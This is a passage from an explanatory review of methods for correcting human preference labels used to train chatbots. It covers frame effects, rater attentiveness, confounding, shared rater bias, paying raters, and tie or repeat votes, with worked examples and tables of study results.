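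The 49.1% of employees who signed up and the 14.1% who opted out both chose against the default. Under the four assumptions, these shares add up to the 63.2% of employees who were frame-consistent, of whom 0.491/0.632, or 77.7%, preferred to enrol. This estimate has a standard error of only 0.6 percentage points, but the share of all employees who preferred enrolment depends much more on the assumptions.

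| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35% to 100% |
| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and frame-consistent employees are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolment | 49% to 78% |
| All four, and only close calls follow the default | 69% |
| All four, and employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences on average | 75% |
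| All four, and frame-consistent employees have the same preferences as everyone else | 78% |

The last row is the least plausible. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be frame-consistent than those who earned under $20,000. Among frame-consistent employees, the highest earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The default therefore had the most effect on groups that were less keen to enrol.

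The firm did not assign the policies at random. Goldin and Reck consider the two groups of employees similar, but 58% of those hired under automatic enrolment earned less than $30,000, compared with 48% of those hired earlier. Lower earners were less likely to want the pension, so a simple comparison may understate the effect of the default. The estimates of 69% and 75% are less vulnerable because they compare employees within demographic groups.

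Some evidence suggests that the estimated preferences reflect real reasons. Employees had to stay for two years to keep the firm's contributions, and groups whose members tended to leave sooner were less likely to prefer enrolment. This relationship explained over 90% of the variation between groups. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the figures for young and low-paid employees could also be low because these groups are more prone to put present spending ahead of future income.

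Knowing what employees prefer may not be enough to choose the best default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, showed that it also matters why people stick with defaults. If they have good reason to avoid the effort of opting out, the best policy tends to minimise the number who need to do so. If they are making a mistake, it may be better to push everyone to choose actively.

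### Can the data contradict the assumptions?

A simple test can show that frame monotonicity is false. If any group chooses an option less often when the frame favours it, some of its members must be frame-defiers. The pension data pass this test, because enrolment was higher under the automatic policy in every demographic group. A developer could run the same test on raters grouped by language or experience. Passing is only weak evidence for frame monotonicity, because frame-defiers may be a minority in every group.

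Menus with more options allow other tests. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) studied frames that can only raise the value a person sees in an option, such as a "recommended" label. Removing the label from an option that an individual did not choose should therefore leave their choice unchanged.

The test is less obvious for a population. In one of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, 70% of people choose option a when nothing has a label, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. The model cannot explain this decline, although it looks like what the model predicts. Labelling either b or c alone draws 25% of people away from a. Anyone who leaves a when both have labels must prefer a labelled b or a labelled c to a, and so would also have left when only that option had a label. At most 50% of people can therefore leave, so at least 20% should still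 choose a.

It is harder to test whether the frame leaves preferences unchanged. Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues argue in *The default pull* that a default can affect people's preferences by prompting them to consider whether they prefer it. People may also take a default as advice, and raters might similarly assume that a website lists its best answer first. In that case, order carries information about quality and is not purely a frame.

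The estimator cannot detect an error that raters make under every frame. Suppose X contains a false claim in its last paragraph, which no rater reaches. If 90% of raters choose X in both orders, the estimator classifies everyone as frame-consistent and puts the share who prefer X at 90%, even if all of them would reject it after reading the claim. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method is no better than ordinary analysis in such cases, because it corrects only for frames that the researcher has varied.

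A developer can vary several frames at once. Suppose the developer also labels one answer "recommended" at random, and raters are more likely to choose the labeled answer. In an appendix, Goldin and Reck suggest comparing the two most extreme presentations, which here are X first with the label and X second with the label on Y. If 75% choose X in the first case and 30% in the second, 55% of raters are frame-consistent, and the share of the population that prefers X could be anywhere from 30% to 75%. This range is wider than the 40% to 65% found by varying order alone, because that calculation treated raters whom the label could sway as choosing what they preferred.

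## Which corrections have been tried on human feedback, and how well do they work?

Developers can randomise the order of two answers, but they can't vary every influence on a rater, and they have already collected much of their data. Researchers have tried two kinds of correction. One keeps the labels and changes the statistical model used to interpret them, while the other changes how developers collect the labels.

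### Inferring each user's attentiveness

Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users understand their own questions well, but they have little reason to read both answers carefully. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one will choose each about half the time.

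In their model, a user chooses the stronger model's answer with probability

½ + η·(μ − ½).

μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (tossing a coin) to 1 (always judging carefully). If μ = 0.8, a user with η = 0.5 chooses that answer 65% of the time.

Cai and Li estimate attentiveness with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating who is attentive and updating the estimates for the whole population. Suppose every user is either fully attentive or tosses a coin, and μ = 0.8. Each of 100 users judges ten pairs. Sixty users choose the stronger model eight times, and the other 40 choose it five times.

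1. The algorithm starts with a guess, such as that half of all users are attentive.
2. In the expectation step, it uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that each user is attentive. An attentive user would produce a given record of eight wins and two losses with probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067, and a coin-tosser with probability 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0010. Users with eight wins are therefore 87% likely to be attentive. For users with five wins, the figure is 10%.
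3. In the maximisation step, it averages these probabilities over all users. The result, 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.56, replaces the first guess of 0.5.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing, here at about 60%.

The full algorithm also estimates how attentive each type of user is, or fits a smooth distribution of attentiveness across users. The company can then discard votes from users who are probably careless.

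The votes alone do not determine how attentive users are. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for every user. They suggest estimating it from expert labels on a few tens of pairs. But with 30 labels, an estimate of 0.8 would have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

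One correction is to drop the raters who seem least attentive. One study tested this on 400 simulated users, who each judged 50 pairs of answers. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless choices were random. Training a chatbot on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, instead of on everyone, raised its win rate against its original version by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. Filtering made no difference when both answers in a pair came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

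These simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. A real user who likes short answers might carefully choose the weaker model half the time, and the filter would discard their votes. It would keep the votes of someone who only glances at the layout, if that happens to lead them to the stronger model nearly every time, as it might. With real users, η would measure how often someone picks the expected winner, which depends only partly on attention.

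### When users judge answers to their own questions

Using people's own questions causes another problem, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse using causal inference in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). Medical experts tend to ask technical questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers. Their expertise is then a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both which answers they see and how they judge them.

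Suppose experts prefer the answer with jargon 80% of the time and other people prefer it 20% of the time. If experts write 90% of the technical questions, jargon wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the votes on those questions. A learner trained without data on who voted will use jargon to answer technical questions, even when a worried patient asks them.

A learner can avoid this error if the questions and answers that raters see are unrelated to their preferences, and if every relevant combination can occur in the data. Questions that raters write themselves violate the first condition. If each rater's expertise or aims are known, the learner can adjust for them, but the data must still include experts and non-experts judging similar questions.

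Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on the relabelled version of HH-RLHF described earlier, and told the reward models which standard applied to each label. When the training data always paired helpfulness with requests for help, and harmlessness with attempts to provoke harmful answers, all three reward models were right less than 55% of the time on the opposite pairing, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as they mixed the pairings. A model trained to ignore clues about the type of question did better than a simpler one, but it could not make up for combinations entirely missing from the training data.

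Qualities that usually occur together cause a milder version of this problem. In a second experiment, an artificial rater gave a weight of ¼ to truthfulness and ¾ to following instructions. The researchers then tested reward models on answers where the two qualities tended to conflict. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training and 59.7% when their correlation was 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset. More data would eventually fix this, because some answers have one quality without the other.

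One remedy is to assign questions to raters at random, but raters would then judge answers to questions they may not understand or care about, which loses the advantage Cai and Li hoped to gain from users. A developer could compromise by also sending a random sample of users' questions to other people.

### Removing a bias that raters share

If nearly all raters favour long answers, discarding the careless ones will not remove the bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, adapt direct preference optimisation to this case. The developer declares a feature that should not count, such as length, and the method assumes that rater k judges answer y by

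r(y) + θₖ·g(y),

where r(y) is the answer's real value, g(y) is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the rater's bias. Training estimates the biases along with the values, but the chatbot learns only from the values.

We can estimate from the votes how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how biased they all are. Suppose two answers are equally good apart from length, and one rater picks the longer one 73% of the time and another 88%. Their log-odds are 1 and 2. The raters could have biases of 1 and 2 if length is worth nothing, or biases of 0 and 1 if length is worth 1. Ferrara and colleagues proved that no number of votes can distinguish these cases. By default, their method leaves the chatbot using the feature about as often as it did before training on preferences, but a developer can choose a different target.

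Position on the screen would not have this ambiguity in their model, because a developer can vary it without changing the answers.

Ferrara and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the first, they added signatures to chatbot answers and had 60 simulated raters vote on them. The raters had planted biases towards names that signal a gender or race. In the second, they used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real people, and declared length the unwanted feature. The table gives results for the smaller of their two main models, using a single bias shared by all raters.

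| Feature | Before preference training | Ordinary training | BA-DPO | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded names (simulated raters) | 50% | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| Black-coded names (simulated raters) | 52% | 99% | 61% | 81% |
| Average answer length (real raters) | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 341 tokens | 45% |

The larger model gave similar results, with 95%, 93% and 50% of the shift removed.

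The simulations show that the method can remove a bias when the researchers know how much to remove. The MultiPref result is harder to judge because nobody knows how long the answers should be. Ferrara and colleagues also measured how well each trained chatbot's implied scores predicted raters' votes on new pairs. After ordinary training, the predictions were 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points. An older correction designed only for length removed more of the extra words but reversed the gap, which suggests that it overcorrected. The study did not have people judge the final chatbots.

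Estimating a separate bias for each rater barely changed the chatbot. The chatbot has no information about who voted, so only the bias that raters share can affect it, and the votes cannot determine that shared bias. The correction therefore depends on the developer's decision that a feature should not count, and it misses anything the developer forgets to declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of two planted biases, the other remained.

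### Checking raters and paying them

Companies can also check raters while they work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a rater judges a share η of items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. They compare two ways of estimating η.

The usual way to measure how often a rater is careful is to have an expert judge some of the same items. The rater agrees with the expert with probability ½(1 + c·η), where η is the share of items the rater judges carefully and c depends on how clear the comparisons are. Suppose that on every item, 70% of careful people prefer the same answer and the expert has a 70% chance of preferring it too. Then c = 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful with only 80% of items agrees 56.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculated that a company would need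 to check about 100 to 500 labels per rater in three of four existing datasets. They point out that a company that could afford so many expert labels could hire the experts as raters instead.

The alternative is to have raters answer some items twice. A rater gives the same answer both times with probability ½(1 + s·η), where η is the share of items the rater judges carefully and s measures how consistent a careful rater's answers are. If s = 0.9, a rater who is always careful matches 95% of the time and one who is careful with 80% of items matches 86% of the time, a much larger difference. In this example, by the paper's formula for statistical information, a single repeat gives about as much information as 90 expert checks if the rater is careful with 90% of items.

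However, the company has to know s to use this method. Attentive people in the kidney study departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, although Liu and colleagues expect careful raters to be steady. These rates imply matching answers on 68% to 89% of repeats, so s would be between 0.36 and 0.77 even if the people were careful every time. A company that assumed s = 0.9 and saw a match rate of 68% would conclude that a perfectly careful rater had been careful with only 40% of items. Repeats would still be more informative than expert checks in the example above, but the company would need items of known difficulty to interpret them.

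Liu and colleagues also compared two ways to pay raters based on these checks, a bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the match rate. Both fall short of an ideal contract, in which the company can see each rater's effort directly. Increasing the number of checked items from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 25% of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus.

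These results are mathematical proofs, and the contracts were not tested on raters. The model also leaves out an easy way to cheat. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice on every repeat and earn the most money with almost no reading. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage the kind of shared bias that BA-DPO tries to remove.

### Training raters to fit the model

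A developer can also try to get raters to follow the preference model that the learner assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a map. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Because the researchers had first taught everyone these values, they knew what a learner should infer.

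The first preference model tested in the paper, partial return, predicts that people prefer the clip that earns more points. The second predicts that they prefer the clip with better decisions. Suppose one vehicle drives three squares away from its destination to collect a coin, while another drives three squares towards it. The first vehicle earns −2 points and the second −3, so the partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip. The decision model predicts a preference for the second, because the detour adds six moves for one coin. A third model, used only when chance affected the game, is based on how much a clip improves the vehicle's expected final score.

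| Study | Model the researchers aimed for | People (treated / control) | Did choices move towards the model? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score under the model | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Decision | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people to use the model | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| | Decision | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
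| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Decision | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| | Decision | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reword the question in a game with chance | Expected final score | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| | Decision | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

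The first study is a proof of concept, because a developer who could display these scores would already know what people value. Training is more practical but may be tiring. In the new game, people who had learned to use the decision model reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return.

The easiest correction is to reword the question. The fourth study compared the ordinary question, "Which path do you prefer?", with alternatives that asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or showed "better decision-making". The effects were small and not always as intended. In the game with chance, the question designed to promote the third model significantly shifted choices towards the decision model instead.

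The last four studies had only nine or ten people per group, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results. The last column is based on the researchers' reading of graphs, not on a statistical test. These preference models are largely the same for a single chatbot answer, so the findings matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

The studies give some evidence that training helps people express values they already hold. Participants knew what the points were worth, and in most cases the learner recovered those values more reliably after the intervention. But in the second study, people trained to use partial return followed that model more closely and the learner did worse, so a better fit between raters and the model does not guarantee a better estimate of what raters value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to a weakness in what the partial-return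 model can identify.

This risk is greater with chatbot answers, because nobody knows the right scores in advance. Suppose a developer trains raters to count factual errors and choose the answer with fewer. The labels will become more consistent and a reward model will predict them well, but they will no longer reflect that some raters also care about kindness. The developer will have measured how well people apply the rule. That is useful if the developer wants to measure factual errors, but the developer should not describe the result as people's preferences.

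Rewording the question can also change what raters judge. For example, a winning lottery ticket is a better outcome than a losing one, but buying either may have been a bad decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions and combine them, so that one question doesn't have to capture everything a rater values.

### Asking for the best of three

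Showing raters three answers instead of two can reveal differences in taste that would otherwise be missed. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider data in which each person makes only one choice. Suppose half of people like detail and the other half dislike it equally strongly. Votes on every pair of answers then split 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared about detail.

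Now suppose people choose among a detailed, a medium and a brief answer. These score 2, 0 and −2 for the half who like detail, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. With β = 1, the Boltzmann choice rule predicts that 44% will choose the detailed answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the brief one. If nobody cared about the level of detail, a third would choose each answer.

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that choices among three or more options can identify the full distribution of people's tastes. The theorem assumes that each person follows the Boltzmann rule and values each option as a weighted sum of its known features. The features must vary enough and be unrelated to people's tastes, and this last condition would again fail when people write their own questions. Having each person choose between many varied pairs would also work, but the number of pairs must grow with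 the number of features.

To test the idea, the researchers simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. They then used an expectation-maximisation algorithm to sort the users into types and train a chatbot for each type. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, accuracy rose from 52% and 55% to 58% for the two opposite personalities, but fell slightly for the third, from 65% to 63%. Chatbots trained with the users' true types reached 71% to 77%, so choosing among three phrases closed only part of the gap for the opposite personalities.

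The theorem also assumes that everyone weighs all three answers. If nobody cared about detail, and 35% of people weighed all three answers while the rest overlooked the medium one, the votes would again split 44%, 12% and 44%. A learner that assumes full attention would wrongly infer two groups with opposing preferences.

### Repeats with an "unsure" button

Forced choices can also hide a lack of preference. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties, so that raters don't have to pick a winner. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show why a developer may need both an "unsure" button and planned repeats, since a 50–50 vote can have three different causes.

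| Cause of the 50–50 vote | Raters who contradict themselves on a repeat | Raters who press "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference wavers from moment to moment | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either answer | 50% | 100% |

Asking raters the same question again cannot by itself separate wavering from having no strict preference. Giving them a button to report no preference cannot by itself separate wavering from firm disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the two methods together determine how much raters persistently disagree and how many have no strict preference. A developer could then average out the wavering, train different chatbots for people who firmly disagree, or ask more questions where people are unsure.

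Like Aiyer and Shao's method, the proof assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent. It also assumes that raters without a preference are equally likely to pick either option when forced to choose. The researchers tested the method only on simulated data built to match these assumptions. They used 512 ordinary votes per question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with the button. MultiPref has four votes per comparison, so a developer could collect this many votes for only a few questions.

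An "unsure" vote is as ambiguous as the "neither" vote discussed earlier, so a developer who wants to measure attention would need a separate button for unread answers.

### Does any correction reveal what a rater considered?

The methods estimate different hidden quantities, and few have been tried with people.

| Method | What it tries to find | What it has to assume | Whose judgements it used |
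|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Li | Each user's attentiveness | The stronger model's true win rate | Simulated users |
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Choices in situations a person did not face | Known aims, with enough overlap in questions | Existing human labels and simulated ones |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Bias towards a declared feature | How much the feature should count | Simulated raters and existing human votes |
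| Liu and colleagues | The share of items a rater judges carefully | How steady a careful rater is | Existing datasets, with no new study of raters |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Values, after making people fit the model | That the new procedure leaves values unchanged | People, in five new studies |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | The mix of tastes | Full attention to three options | Simulated users |
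| Saravanan and colleagues | Lasting disagreement and lack of preference | Independent repeats and honest use of the button | Simulated raters |

None of these corrections identifies a rater's consideration set. The methods of Cai and Li and of Liu and colleagues come closest. They find careless raters and give their votes less weight, but they estimate only an average for each person, which doesn't show which answer the person skipped or whether the person stopped halfway.

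These corrections can also miss the most damaging inattention. In the earlier example, all 100 raters would prefer answer B if they read both, but 70 read only A and choose it. If all 100 do the same when the question is repeated, every rater looks perfectly consistent and nobody presses "unsure", so the method of Saravanan and colleagues finds strong, lasting disagreement and recommends a different chatbot for each group. A check for self-consistency would keep all 100 raters. If A came from the stronger model and the same thing happened on many questions, Cai and Li's filter would keep the raters who had skipped an answer and discard those who had read both.
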